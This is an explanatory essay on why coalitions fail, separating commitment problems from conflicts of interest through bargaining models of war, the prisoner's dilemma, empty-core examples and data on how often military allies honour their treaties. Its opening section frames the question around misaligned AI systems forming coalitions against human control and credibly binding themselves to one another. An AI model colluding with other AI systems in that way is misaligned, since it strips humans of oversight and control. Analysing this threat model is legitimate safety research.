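# How Often Coalitions Fail from Commitment Problems Rather Than Conflicting Interests

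## What is a commitment problem, and how does it differ from a conflict of interest?

A coalition is two or more parties who agree to act together toward an end while keeping separate interests. Military alliances, cartels, multi-party governments and joint ventures are all coalitions. Many break up before they achieve their purpose. Sometimes the members turn out to want things that no agreement could reconcile, which is a conflict of interest. At other times, an agreement exists that every member would prefer to a break-up, but it fails because at least one member would later gain by going back on it and nothing would prevent that. Political scientists and economists call this a commitment problem.

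Some researchers worry that several misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, could combine against human control. The difference between commitment problems and conflicts of interest matters for how often such coalitions would fail. If AI systems could bind themselves better than people can, they would escape the failures that happen only because partners cannot rely on each other's promises. This ability would not help partners with incompatible goals, who would never sign even a perfect contract. No published study gives the share of coalition failures due to each cause, so any estimate has to come from evidence on particular kinds of coalition. Sorting that evidence requires more precise definitions than the everyday ones.

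### Five causes of failure

Real coalitions also fail because members quarrel over shares, misjudge one another or have bad luck. The table illustrates five causes with the example of two friends, Ana and Ben, who are thinking of opening a café.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment problem | A deal that all prefer to no deal fails because at least one party would later gain by breaking it and nothing stops that party | Ana would put in her savings if Ben were sure to stay three years. Once she has spent the money he could leave for a better job, so she keeps it in the bank |
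| Conflict of interest | The parties' goals differ so much that no available deal leaves all of them better off than going separate ways | Ana wants a quiet tearoom and Ben a late bar, and each would sooner run a small place alone than share the other's |
| Disagreement over terms | Deals that would benefit everyone exist, but the parties cannot settle on one | Either would accept 40 percent of the profits. Both hold out for 60 until someone else takes the lease |
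| Private information | One party knows something about its own strength, costs or intentions and has reason to misstate it | Ana says she has another offer and needs a larger share. Ben takes this for a bluff, and it was true |
| Outside shock | An event not of the members' making ends the coalition | The building burns down |

"Conflict of interest" also has a looser meaning. When Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe a conflict of interest as necessary but not sufficient for war, they mean only that two states want different things. In that sense, Ana and Ben have a conflict of interest whenever they haggle. Under the stricter definition in the table, they have one only if no division of the gains and no side payment would make the partnership worth having for both.

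### Fearon's bargaining model

The clearest account of the difference comes from the study of war. War destroys lives and property on both sides, so both governments would do better to agree beforehand on roughly the division that the fighting would produce. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that most existing explanations did not show why governments fight instead, and he built a small model to show what such an explanation would need.

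Two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a stretch of territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and B wins with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, fighting leaves A worse off by c_A and B by c_B, in the same units as the prize. On average, then, a fight is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. If they instead divide the prize peacefully, A gets a share x and B gets 1 − x. A does better than by fighting if x is more than p − c_A. B does better if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − c_B, that is, if x is less than p + c_B. Both sides therefore do better than by fighting at any x between p − c_A and p + c_B. This bargaining range has width c_A + c_B, the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

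If A has a probability p = 0.6 of winning a prize worth 1, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, then fighting is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both better off than war, and at 0.6 each side gains 0.1.

The result needs three assumptions: there is a true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently; neither side prefers an even chance of everything or nothing to a sure half; and the prize is divisible. Fearon doubted that many prizes are truly indivisible, because states can pay each other, trade one issue against another or draw lots. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) later reclassified even the indivisible ones as commitment problems. Lake and Wan report that this way of thinking has displaced the older view of war in widely used textbooks, but they think the main challenge to it is the question of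 whether leaders decide rationally at all.

If a bargaining range exists, something else must keep the parties from reaching a deal within it or sticking to one. One possible cause is private information. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.7. If fighting costs each side 0.1 of the prize, A will refuse anything under 0.5 and B anything under 0.6, and the two demands add up to more than the prize. Talking may not resolve the disagreement, because each side has reason to exaggerate and knows the other does too. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put the odds at even. Japan could not have convinced the Russians by announcing how good its army was, and explaining its war plan would have spoiled the plan.

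The model also shows how a true conflict of interest can arise. Fearon denied that rational states face one in the strict sense when the alternative is war, because war causes losses on both sides and so leaves a range of settlements that both prefer to fighting. Coalition partners, however, can often just part, and may lose little by doing so. If a joint project earns 1, and A could earn 0.5 alone and B 0.3, A's share can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, the same range as before. But if A could earn 0.8 alone, the partners would need at least 1.1 between them, which is more than the project earns, so no division would satisfy both.

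*Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) uses the name Deadlock for games in which at least one player prefers mutual non-cooperation to cooperation. It also reports the political scientist Harrison Wagner's advice that anyone who sees conflict should suspect Deadlock first, and only then ask why the parties failed to realise a common interest. This advice is useful when counting commitment problems, because a coalition's failure does not prove that its members ever had a possible deal that they all preferred to no deal.

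### When power shifts

A commitment problem can make a bargain fail even when the parties know everything about each other and agree about the odds. Fearon's main case is a shift in power.

Suppose A and B divide a prize of 1 today and another prize of 1 tomorrow. B is in decline, so it would win a fight with probability 0.7 today but only 0.3 tomorrow. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.2, and whoever wins a fight today takes both prizes. For simplicity, tomorrow counts as much as today.

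If B fights today, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2. If it keeps the peace, A will be stronger tomorrow. Fighting then would be worth only 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 to B, so A can offer 0.1 and B will accept. The most A can give B today is the whole of today's prize, which is worth 1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 to B, which is less than the 1.2 it expects from fighting today, so B attacks.

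War leaves both sides worse off than a binding deal would. A gets 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.4 from war. If A could bind itself to giving B a share of 0.65 in each period, B would receive 1.3 and A 0.7. But B can't rely on the promise, because it can foresee that A will have every reason to cut the share to 0.1 in the second period. Neither side is deceitful or mistaken. As Fearon pointed out, the declining side can have reason to fight even if it doesn't fear a later attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown.

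The example assumes that A can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer tomorrow. If the two instead split tomorrow's savings from peace evenly, B would get 0.3, peace would be worth up to 1.3, and there would be no war. A larger shift in power leads to war even without that assumption. If B's chance of winning falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and war costs each side 0.1, fighting today is worth 1.7 to B. Tomorrow A could get 0.8 by force and cannot credibly promise to accept less, so peace is worth at most 1.2 to B however the two bargain.

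Powell gives a general condition for this in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*. The bargaining surplus is what remains of the total to be divided after subtracting what each side could secure on its own. Bargaining must break down if the amount the rising side could secure on its own grows by more than this surplus. In the last example, A's amount grows by 0.7, from 0.1 to 0.8, and the surplus is 0.2. Powell conceded that the condition seems to require very large shifts. The strongest statistical support he could cite came from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose power limit what their successors can do, and he thought this evidence had limited relevance where institutions are weak. He described the turn towards commitment problems as a research "bet" and left open how much shifting power would explain.

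Sometimes an agreement itself shifts power between the parties. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, the Finns refused largely because they feared he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both governments had clearly wished to avoid. A coalition partner who must hand over money, technology or territory at the start faces the same risk.

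### The same logic between two partners

A commitment problem can arise without an army. Suppose that two partners have each promised to work hard on a joint project. If both keep their word, each gains 3. If both shirk, each gains 1. If only one shirks, the shirker gains 5 and the other gains nothing. Each partner therefore gains more by shirking, whether the other works (5 rather than 3) or shirks (1 rather than 0). Both shirk and gain 1 each, though both would have preferred 3.

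This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is the plainest form of commitment problem because both partners would gladly sign an enforceable contract to work. The name comes from a story about two suspects whom a prosecutor tempts to inform on each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a more everyday example, in which two people would each like to swap caps, but each does better by keeping their own cap whatever the other does. Any exchange has some of the same problem if the two sides don't hand over their goods at the same time and no court can enforce the deal.

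Partners who expect to meet again may be able to cooperate without the contract. Suppose that after each round there is a chance w of another, and that each partner works until the other shirks, then shirks in every later round. Working brings 3 a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − w). Shirking brings 5 at once and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + w/(1 − w). The totals are equal at w = 0.5, and working brings more above that point. At w = 0.8, working brings 15 and shirking 9. At w = 0.3, working brings about 4.3 and shirking about 5.4, so cooperation fails in the first round. Repetition therefore helps only when partners value future rounds enough to give up the immediate gain from shirking. A partner who is short of money or about to leave office values those rounds less.

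Repeated play can also fail to sustain cooperation when cheating is detected slowly, because the cheat enjoys the gain for longer. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, includes the delay before discovery in his condition for a deal to hold, and finds that lopsided deals between equals are harder to sustain than even ones. Cooperation can also fail if both partners know when the game ends, since they then have no reason to cooperate in the last round, hence none in the round before, and so on back to the start. Swistak (2025), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, lists a commonly known length and heavy discounting of the future as conditions under which the repeated game stays as inefficient as the single one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, people play long games of fixed length much as they play open-ended ones, except in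 the last few rounds.

Commitment problems are worst when a betrayal leaves the victim unable to retaliate. Fearon's 1995 article describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. However long they might otherwise have lived side by side, the threat of later punishment deters neither, because the victim would be dead. Between states, the danger comes from the advantage of striking first. In the earlier example, with a prize of 1 and war costs of 0.1 for each side, suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first but 0.45 if B does. A will then refrain from attacking only if it gets at least 0.65, and B only if A gets no more than 0.55. No division meets both conditions, so although some bargains are still better for both than war, none will hold without an enforcer.

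When states care more about the future, a deal is easier to keep but harder to reach. In Fearon's 1998 model, two states must first choose between two deals, each holding out for the one it prefers, and then live under the deal they choose. The more they care about the future, the more the better deal is worth to each of them and the longer they hold out. Suppose that one deal gives state A 0.6 a year, the other gives it 0.4, and each side loses 0.1 a year without a deal. If neither gives way at once, the expected wait in the model is 0.2 divided by the yearly discount rate, which is two years at 10 percent and ten years at 2 percent.

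### The enforcement test

These examples suggest that we can sort actual failures by asking whether the coalition would have survived with an enforcer who noticed every breach of its members' promises, made each breach unprofitable, and charged nothing.

Such an enforcer solves the commitment problems. B accepts its 0.65 a period and does not attack, the two partners work and earn 3 each, and the gunslingers do not shoot each other. The enforcer does not help the partners who need 1.1 from a project that yields 1, because there is no promise to enforce. Two states holding out for different deals still have to choose one, since the enforcer will uphold either. They may even hold out longer, because the winner's advantage is now sure to last. Japan still cannot convince Russia, because an enforcer can hold a government to its promises but cannot make its boasts believable. Enforcing a contract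 also does not help when the problem is a fire.

A commitment problem can exist without a broken promise, because parties who foresee a breach never sign an agreement. Fearon thought that a Russian pledge of restraint in the Balkans before 1914 would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Conversely, a partner may break a promise because circumstances have changed so much that the deal no longer benefits everyone. An enforcer could make that partner stay, but the coalition would then have an unwilling member. Only a broad count of commitment problems includes such cases.

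## Can the two causes be separated?

Jackson and Morelli (2009), in *The Reasons for Wars*, call commitment problems "probably the single most pervasive reason for bargaining failure". They also note that researchers had done little systematic work across many wars to show which causes are common and which are rare. Better data would help, but theorists disagree about what counts as a commitment problem and many failures have more than one cause, so any percentage would still depend on the counting rules chosen.

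### How far the label stretches

Jackson and Morelli list five reasons why rational parties fail to reach a bargain: private information, commitment problems, indivisible prizes, leaders whose interests differ from their country's, and the difficulties of bargaining among three or more parties. Powell recognised only two broad causes, private information and commitment, partly because he argued that disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems.

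Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a holy city that neither will divide. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and the war would destroy a fifth of the city's value. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B. Drawing lots for the city, with a 60 percent chance for A, would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, so both prefer it to war. But if A loses the draw, it has nothing, and war is still worth 0.48 to it, so it will fight anyway. Powell compares the draw to arbitration between two firms, which saves them the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser cannot then go to court.

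Powell's argument is sound for wars, but it moves a whole class of cases from conflicting interests to commitment problems without any new facts about them. Two historians using the same archive will therefore report different shares for the two causes if one codes the holy city as an indivisible prize and the other follows Powell.

Powell saw that "commitment problem" could become a catch-all label. He argued that a single mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, links three kinds of war that Fearon had described separately. One is preventive war, in which a declining state attacks while it still can. Preemptive attack also fits, because a state that holds back gives its rival the advantage of surprise. In the earlier example, A won with probability 0.75 if it struck first and 0.45 if B did, so holding back could lower A's chance by 0.3, more than the 0.2 that the two sides together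 would save by keeping the peace.

The mechanism also covers bargaining over things that themselves confer power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Powell reports Fearon's result that if each small concession shifts the odds of winning a war only slightly, one side can keep conceding and the two never fight. War comes when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, shifts the odds abruptly. Powell's formula puts the necessary jump at 25 percentage points for very patient states, if war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake and the state under pressure to concede makes the offers. Jackson and Morelli describe a remedy based on the same principle: a series of transfers timed so that the recipient always gains more by waiting for the next one than by attacking.

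Powell added a mechanism that needs no shift in power. If two patient states must together spend 25 percent of their resources every year on deterring each other, and a war would permanently destroy only 20 percent, at least one of them will prefer war. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. Coalition partners can face a milder version of this problem. If monitoring each other costs more than the joint project earns, they will part, even though an enforcer who charged nothing would have kept them together. The record would contain no breach, because nobody cheated.

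Domestic politics makes the two causes even harder to separate. A ruling faction may choose war because victory helps it stay in office, even though the country would do better by settling. Powell treats this as a commitment problem, since the opposition cannot credibly promise to compensate the rulers after they lose power. Jackson and Morelli attribute it to leaders' interests, though they allow that a failure of contracting may underlie it. For coalitions, the simplest rule is to consider only whether the promises members make to each other are credible. Under this rule, a government that leaves an alliance to stay in power at home counts as a case of conflicting interests, even if a failed domestic bargain led it to leave.

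### What tips a case over

Even researchers who agree on the labels may be unable to observe what turns a dangerous situation into a failure. Gartzke (1999) made this argument about wars in *War Is in the Error Term*, using an example in which two states can either split $100 or fight for all of it at even odds.

Suppose fighting would cost A $20 and B between $0 and $40, with every amount in that range equally likely and only B knowing its own cost. B values war at $50 minus that cost and will refuse any smaller offer. A's best offer is $40, which B refuses if fighting would cost it less than $10, so one dispute in four ends in war. (In Gartzke's version, A bases its demand on the average opponent, and the chance of war is 50%.) A's offer already reflects everything A knows about B, so the wars differ from the settlements only in what A could not know. A historian with A's information could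 not have predicted which disputes would end in war. Gartzke concluded that theory can identify which states might fight, but that guesses about which of those will fight may be little better than chance.

In a case study, a misjudgement that set off a break-up may have done harm only because the parties could not rely on each other's promises. A historian who looks for the decisive moment will often find such a misjudgement and so tend to blame private information. The enforcement test does not depend on what set off the break-up. If the trigger is partly chance, estimates of how often each cause is responsible across many cases will be more reliable than a judgement about one case.

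Gartzke also tried to explain commitment problems as a form of uncertainty. Most wars end in a settlement. He argued that if the rivals could foresee that settlement, they could sign it before fighting, and if they could not, their problem was uncertainty rather than commitment. In his view, commitment would be a separate cause only where no settlement could hold. Such wars would have to continue until one side could no longer fight, a prospect so terrible that states would avoid it in all but extreme cases.

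The weak point is that fighting can change which promises need to be kept. In the earlier example of the declining state, the winner of the war also took the future prize, so nobody had to trust a promise about it. A settlement may therefore hold after a war even though the same terms would have failed before it. Jackson and Morelli cite a finding that almost 70 percent of conflicts end in a negotiated settlement. They take this as a reason to explain how commitment problems fade during a war, not to doubt that they exist.

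The length of a war is one possible clue to its cause. Jackson and Morelli reason that a war caused by disagreement over which side is stronger should end once the fighting has settled the question, whereas a war caused by unenforceable promises can continue until the balance of power changes. By that rule, commitment problems appear far more important in civil wars than in wars between states. Powell reports that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, compared with 6 of 78 interstate wars between 1816 and 1985.

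But the diagnosis can fail when both causes are present. Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba (2011) modeled shifting power and private information together in *Information, Commitment, and War*. In their model, learning about the enemy can prolong a war, because a state may become more confident that its opponent will grow unacceptably strong. They concluded that the patterns typical of one cause should appear only when the other is absent.

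The answer can also depend on which outcome one is explaining. Powell doubted that Hitler would have pressed Poland in the spring of 1939 had he known that Britain would stand firm. But he also thought that Hitler was willing to fight Britain sooner or later, since he attacked it in the summer of 1940 for standing firm. On this reading, Hitler's uncertainty about Britain helps explain when the war began but not why it happened. Anyone counting coalition failures should likewise decide in advance to explain why a coalition broke up before achieving its purpose, not why it broke up in a particular month.

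### When there is no surplus to save

All these arguments about war rely on a bargaining range, which exists because fighting destroys something. A coalition may have no such range. The partners in the earlier example together needed 1.1 from a project that earned 1. Neither an enforcer nor Powell's lottery can help them, because their expected shares would still add up to 1.

The war literature cannot show how often conflicts of interest break up coalitions, because its standard model excludes them as a cause by assumption. Jackson and Morelli discuss an exception, in which a leader wants to eradicate another religion and no enforceable deal may be possible.

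Coalitions also differ in how much their members would lose by separating. Two allies facing an invasion may lose everything, while two firms that can return to their own businesses may lose very little. The surplus from cooperating can also disappear after the partners sign, because the joint project earns less or one partner finds something better to do. Fearon remarked in 1998 that the absence of cooperation is a good thing where the parties have no mutual interest in it. A break-up that happens because the surplus has disappeared should be counted as a failed coalition, but no member has lost a deal that all of them wanted.

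### Bargaining first, enforcing later

Disagreement over terms is also hard to separate from commitment. In a 1998 article, Fearon criticised a debate among political scientists over which obstacle was more common. He argued that most agreements have to overcome both in turn, so treating the two as alternatives misdescribes the problem.

Easing one obstacle can also worsen the other, because patience makes a deal easier to keep but slower to reach. Fearon analyzed a case in which each side loses five times the amount in dispute for every year without a deal. At a discount rate of 10 percent, even the slowest equilibrium produces agreement within a year about 63 percent of the time. For more patient sides, with a rate of 2 percent, the same formula gives only about 18 percent. Patience also lengthens the wait in a version where neither side knows how much the other loses from delay.

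If every deal were enforced, some coalitions that would have failed over broken promises might still fail because their members couldn't agree on how to divide the gains. The proportion of failures that involve a commitment problem is therefore an upper limit on the proportion that enforcement would prevent.

Case studies of negotiations tend to find quarrels over terms. Negotiators in the Kennedy Round of trade talks made the key concessions only on the eve of the 1967 deadline, when the US government's negotiating authority was about to expire. Fearon also cites a study of the 1978 Bonn economic summit that found little sign that fear of cheating hampered the talks. But he warns that such evidence cannot show which obstacle matters more. Parties who expect every deal to be unenforceable do not bargain seriously, so their failures rarely appear in studies of negotiations.

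Arms control during the Cold War shows why the two causes are hard to separate. The two sides spent six years negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests, stuck largely on inspections. In 1963 they settled for a limited ban that each could verify from outside the other's territory. Once satellites could be used to count missiles, enforcement was no longer the main obstacle to the next big agreement, and negotiators argued mostly about numbers.

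Three explanations have been given for the arms race of the 1950s. American officials said that no agreement could be enforced without inspections, which makes the race a commitment problem. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most of these officials preferred an unrestrained race to any conceivable agreement, which makes it a conflict of interest. Fearon pointed to a 1955 memorandum in which the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up indefinitely and that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for too little. On this reading, both sides could have gained from a deal, but Washington was holding out for a better one.

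The cause also depends on motive when a state rejects a deal because its partner would gain more. Fearon counts this as a commitment problem if the state fears that its partner will later use the extra strength against it, but as haggling if the state merely wants a larger share. He found little evidence of this fear in the trade disputes that other scholars had used it to explain.

### Three partners and one prize

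Three parties may have no stable agreement even when promises are enforceable. Suppose any two of A, B and C can take 100 and shut out the third, and all three together also get 100. A and B agree on 50 each. C, who has nothing, offers A 60 and keeps 40. B, who now has nothing, offers C 50, and C does better by accepting.

No division is safe from a rival offer. A safe division would have to give each pair at least the 100 it could take by itself, so the three pairs' shares would add up to at least 300. That sum counts each player twice, so the players would need at least 150 in total, but there is only 100. In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no group could improve on by breaking away, and here it is empty. Jackson and Morelli give a similar example with three equally strong countries. They conclude that full information, a divisible prize and enforceable agreements do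 not rule out war among three or more countries.

A binding contract stops the bidding once two players have signed it. If A and B would each pay a heavy penalty for leaving, C's offer comes too late. But the contract does not explain why A and B signed rather than B and C, or why they agreed on 50 each. Before anyone has signed, each player has reason to pair up quickly to avoid being left out.

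In *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core* (1981), the economist Ronald Coase made a stronger case for contracts. He was answering an example by the economists Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen, in which pollution from two factories, A and B, harms a laundry, C. Total profits are highest, at $40,000, if the laundry pays both factories to close. As a pair, A and B could make $15,000, A and C $31,000, and B and C $36,000. A stable division must give each pair at least what it could make on its own, which takes at least half the sum of these figures, or $41,000. The three-way deal falls $1,000 short, so Aivazian and Callen predicted "endless recontracting".

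Coase followed the recontracting through six rounds, dividing each new gain equally between the two firms that made it. On average the firms ended up with about $4,333, $9,333 and $25,333. Aivazian and Callen's illustrative three-way deal gave them $4,750, $9,750 and $25,500, so all three would do better to sign it with penalties for leaving. Instability wastes money here, because two-party deals leave the firms with a total of $39,000 instead of $40,000. In the first example, the players competing for 100 always take the full 100 between them, and a deserter may gain permanently.

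### The broad and the narrow count

These cases require two counts. The broad count includes every failure in which a member broke a promise that enforcement would have made it keep. The narrow count includes only the breaches in which every member, including the one that broke its promise, would still have been better off if all had kept to the signed terms than if they had gone separate ways.

Suppose two states sign a defence treaty worth 3 a year to each, while having no treaty is worth 1. One state then elects a government that wants to be neutral and values the treaty at 0, and the new government withdraws in breach of the terms. An enforcer would have made it stay, so the broad count includes the case. The narrow count leaves it out because the new government prefers having no treaty even to one that both sides keep. If the new government had still valued a working treaty at 3, but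 had broken it by leaving its ally to bear the whole burden, both counts would include the case.

| What happened | Broad count | Narrow count |
|---|---|---|
| Both partners shirk, though each would rather that both worked | Yes | Yes |
| A new government with new aims breaks a treaty | Yes | No |
| A leaves B for a better offer from C, when any two can take 100 | Yes | No |
| The three-way laundry deal collapses into recontracting that leaves all three worse off | Yes | Yes |
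| Partners never agree on shares | No | No |
| Partners foresee a breach and never sign | No | No |

The broad count is closer to the enforcement test, and a good argument for it is that states often sign treaties to bind their successors. The government that signed may have wanted a promise that would survive the next election, and its ally may have disarmed because of that promise. The narrow count is closer to the definition of a commitment problem. It also has the advantage of leaving out coalitions that could continue only with an unwilling member, who would have every reason to do the least that the contract allowed.

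Both counts miss the deals in the last row, although these may be the purest commitment problems. Both also require sources that record who broke which promise. Some sources do not, such as the cartel studies that count cheating and disagreement together, and these can at best give an upper limit.

### Shares that add up to more than 100 percent

The treaty broke because a government had new aims and there was no enforcer. If either cause had been absent, the treaty would have survived, so each is fully responsible for the failure. *The causal pie model* illustrates this with an example from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman. A light at home needs a bulb, a wire, a switch that is on, a power grid and a power source. The room goes dark if any one of them is missing, so each is 100 percent responsible for the light, and the five shares add up to 500 percent.

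In a hypothetical set of 100 failed treaties, 30 failed when a member cheated although its aims had not changed. Another 40 failed when a new government with new aims broke a treaty that an enforcer could have upheld. In the other 30, the members' aims had changed and they left lawfully, so there was no promise to enforce. Enforcement would have saved 70 of the treaties, and unchanged aims would also have saved 70. Both shares are correct, and they add up to 140 percent because the 40 treaties broken by new governments count in both.

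Shares that add up to 100 have to describe combinations of causes instead of single causes. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* does this for illnesses with several causes, giving each class of combinations a weight so that the weights total 100 percent. For the treaties, the combinations are commitment alone (30), commitment together with changed aims (40) and changed aims alone (30). The narrow count is 30 and the broad count is 70, and the difference is the 40 cases with both causes.

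Subtracting another cause's share from 100 percent therefore doesn't give the share of failures due to commitment problems. Suppose a study shows that aims had changed in 70 percent of failures and that the other 30 percent were plain cheating. The broad count of commitment failures could still be anywhere from 30 to 100 percent, depending on how many of the failures with changed aims also involved a broken promise.

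## How often do military allies break their treaties, and what predicts it?

Military alliances are a good place to start because governments write down their promises, and wars show whether they honor them. Estimates of how often allies keep their promises differ, in large part because studies count different things. They range from about a quarter of the time to about three quarters, and one estimate for the years since 1945 is as low as one in seven.

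### From a quarter to three quarters

Around 1980, Alan Sabrosky and, separately, Randolph Siverson and Joel King measured how often states joined their allies in wars since 1815. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a critical review for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI), reports their results as 27 and 23 percent. If such low rates meant that allies usually broke their promises, it would be hard to explain why governments kept negotiating alliances.

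Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, pointed out that many of the allies that did not join their partners' wars had never promised to fight. Many treaties apply only to a war with a particular enemy or in a particular region, and many do not require the partners to join the fighting. The three researchers therefore read the treaties, kept only the wars that triggered an obligation, and checked whether each state had done what it promised. They counted a state that had promised to fight as reliable only if it fought, and a state that had promised neutrality as reliable if it stayed out or joined its partner's side. By this measure, alliances were reliable 74.5 percent of the time.

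Whether an ally has broken a treaty depends on what the treaty required, as Japan's position in 1941 shows. Japan had a pact with Germany that obliged it to help if a new enemy attacked Germany, and a pact with the Soviet Union that obliged it to stay neutral. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union that June, Japan stayed out. This broke neither pact, because Germany was the attacker, but it would be recorded as a failure to support Germany in a count of allies who join wars.

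A sample with many pledges of neutrality or non-aggression will also tend to look more reliable than one of defence pacts alone, because staying neutral usually demands much less of a state than fighting somebody else's war. Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann later applied the same approach to wars up to 2003. According to Storm, they found that states fulfilled 50 percent of all commitments but only 41 percent of defence pacts.

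All these counts test whether an ally joins a war. They do not follow partners who join and then leave early.

### The fall after 1945

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's figure for defence pacts combines two very different periods. Storm reports the overall rate, a rate that appears to cover the years from 1945, and the number of tests in each period. Subtraction gives the figures for the earlier period.

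| Period | Tests of a defence pact | Honoured | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1944 | 59 | 36 | 61% |
| 1945–2003 | 43 | 6 | 14% |
| Whole period | 102 | 42 | 41% |

In *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) collected updated data and used different rules to produce several estimates of alliance reliability. They conclude that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by war over two hundred years and violated about one-third. They also find that reliability was lower after the Second World War, particularly among alliances with more than two members, but they attribute the low figure for these alliances to a small number of closely related cases.

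Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's list of cases after 1945, which Storm reprints, counts each war as a separate test of a treaty, so one weak alliance can fail many times. The list has 44 entries, one more than the total in the table. Seven are for the Arab League, from the Sinai war of 1956 to the Iraq War of 2003, all labelled "violated". Without the League, the honoured share is still only 6 of 37, or 16 percent.

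A second choice is whether to score the alliance or each ally. The list marks the pact between Australia, New Zealand and the United States as violated in the Korean War because the war data that Berkemeier and Fuhrmann used did not count New Zealand as a participant. A later version of the data does count it, so under the same rules the pact would now count as honoured.

If an alliance counts as broken whenever one member fails to help, large alliances will look unreliable even when most members keep their word. Suppose each ally honours its promise with probability 0.9, independently of the others. A state with one partner gets the promised help 90 percent of the time. With six partners, all of them help only 0.9⁶ = 53 percent of the time, and with nineteen, 14 percent. Real allies watch each other, so their decisions are not independent, but the direction of the effect is clear. Because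 multilateral pacts became prominent after 1945, part of the measured fall in reliability may come from this counting rule.

An alliance can also be listed as violated even though a particular member did not break its commitment. The list marks the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO) as violated in the 1971 war between Pakistan, one of its members, and India. The United States had limited its duty under that treaty to cases of communist aggression, so SEATO did not require it to help Pakistan. A separate 1959 agreement did, and the list marks that agreement as violated too.

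### Help that falls short of war

Storm mainly objects to how Berkemeier and Fuhrmann define help. They relied on data that count a state as a participant in a war only if it contributes at least 1,000 troops or suffers at least 100 battle deaths, so an ally that does less is counted as having abandoned its partner.

The data record the American commitment to Taiwan as violated in the 1958 crisis, although the United States gave Taiwan military help. China began shelling Kinmen and Matsu, islands that Taiwan held just off the Chinese coast, in August. The United States sent Taiwan artillery and air-to-air missiles, escorted its supply boats, and landed three howitzers that could fire nuclear shells. The missiles helped Taiwan's pilots win a series of air battles. China declared a ceasefire on 6 October.

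The treaty did not clearly require more. Each side promised to "act to meet the common danger" through its own constitutional procedures, but did not specify how, how much or how soon. Storm still concludes that the wider record of American statements amounted to a moral and perhaps a legal obligation to use force if necessary. The objection to a yes-or-no score based on troops and deaths is that help of this kind can protect an ally well enough to make joining the war unnecessary. The country that helped early would then be scored as having failed its ally.

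Vague terms also leave the weaker partner exposed. The Lieber Institute at West Point says American treaties in the Pacific create a duty to consult and to consider a response, and that this has fed a "fear of abandonment" among virtually all of America's allies in the region. The treaty with the Philippines covers islands under either party's jurisdiction in the Pacific, but some of the region's main disputes are about who has jurisdiction over which islands.

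Storm identifies five entries after 1945 in which the United States owed an ally help, and the data mark all five as violated. Counting those five and the Korean War pact as honoured would raise the total after 1945 from 6 to 12 of 43, or 28 percent, which is still less than half the rate before 1945. To close the gap, many other countries' failures would also have to be counted as honoured, and some plainly can't be. For example, three entries concern the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when Hungary's most powerful ally was the attacker.

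It may matter more that the data include only interstate wars with at least 500 battle deaths within twelve months. They exclude the one time NATO invoked its mutual defence clause, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because the attackers were not a state. They also exclude cases where an alliance deterred an attack, because no war occurred.

### Who breaks a promise, and when

The most detailed study of why allies fail, Leeds's *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), found that states kept about 75 percent of their alliance commitments in wars between 1816 and 1944.

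The study starts from the burdens of an alliance: partners have to coordinate their policies, give up some freedom of action, and risk their reputations if they default. A government that expects to break its word has little reason to accept these burdens, so most of the alliances that governments sign should be reliable. When a state does violate one, either it had unusually little to lose by breaking its promise or something had changed since it signed.

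Leeds found evidence for both. States were more likely to violate a treaty if their power had changed, or if they had changed how they made policy, as when a dictatorship replaces a parliamentary government. Major powers and non-democracies were also more likely to break treaties, and Leeds argued that they face milder consequences for it. A major power can more easily do without future allies, and a ruler who doesn't face free elections has less to fear from voters who dislike broken promises.

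Similar changes also predict which alliances end in peacetime. Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, studied 304 alliances between pairs of states, signed from 1816 to 1989. Earlier researchers had mostly looked for changes within the same five-year period as the break-up. Leeds and Savun instead compared conditions in each year with those at signing, reasoning that the original conditions had made the alliance worth having.

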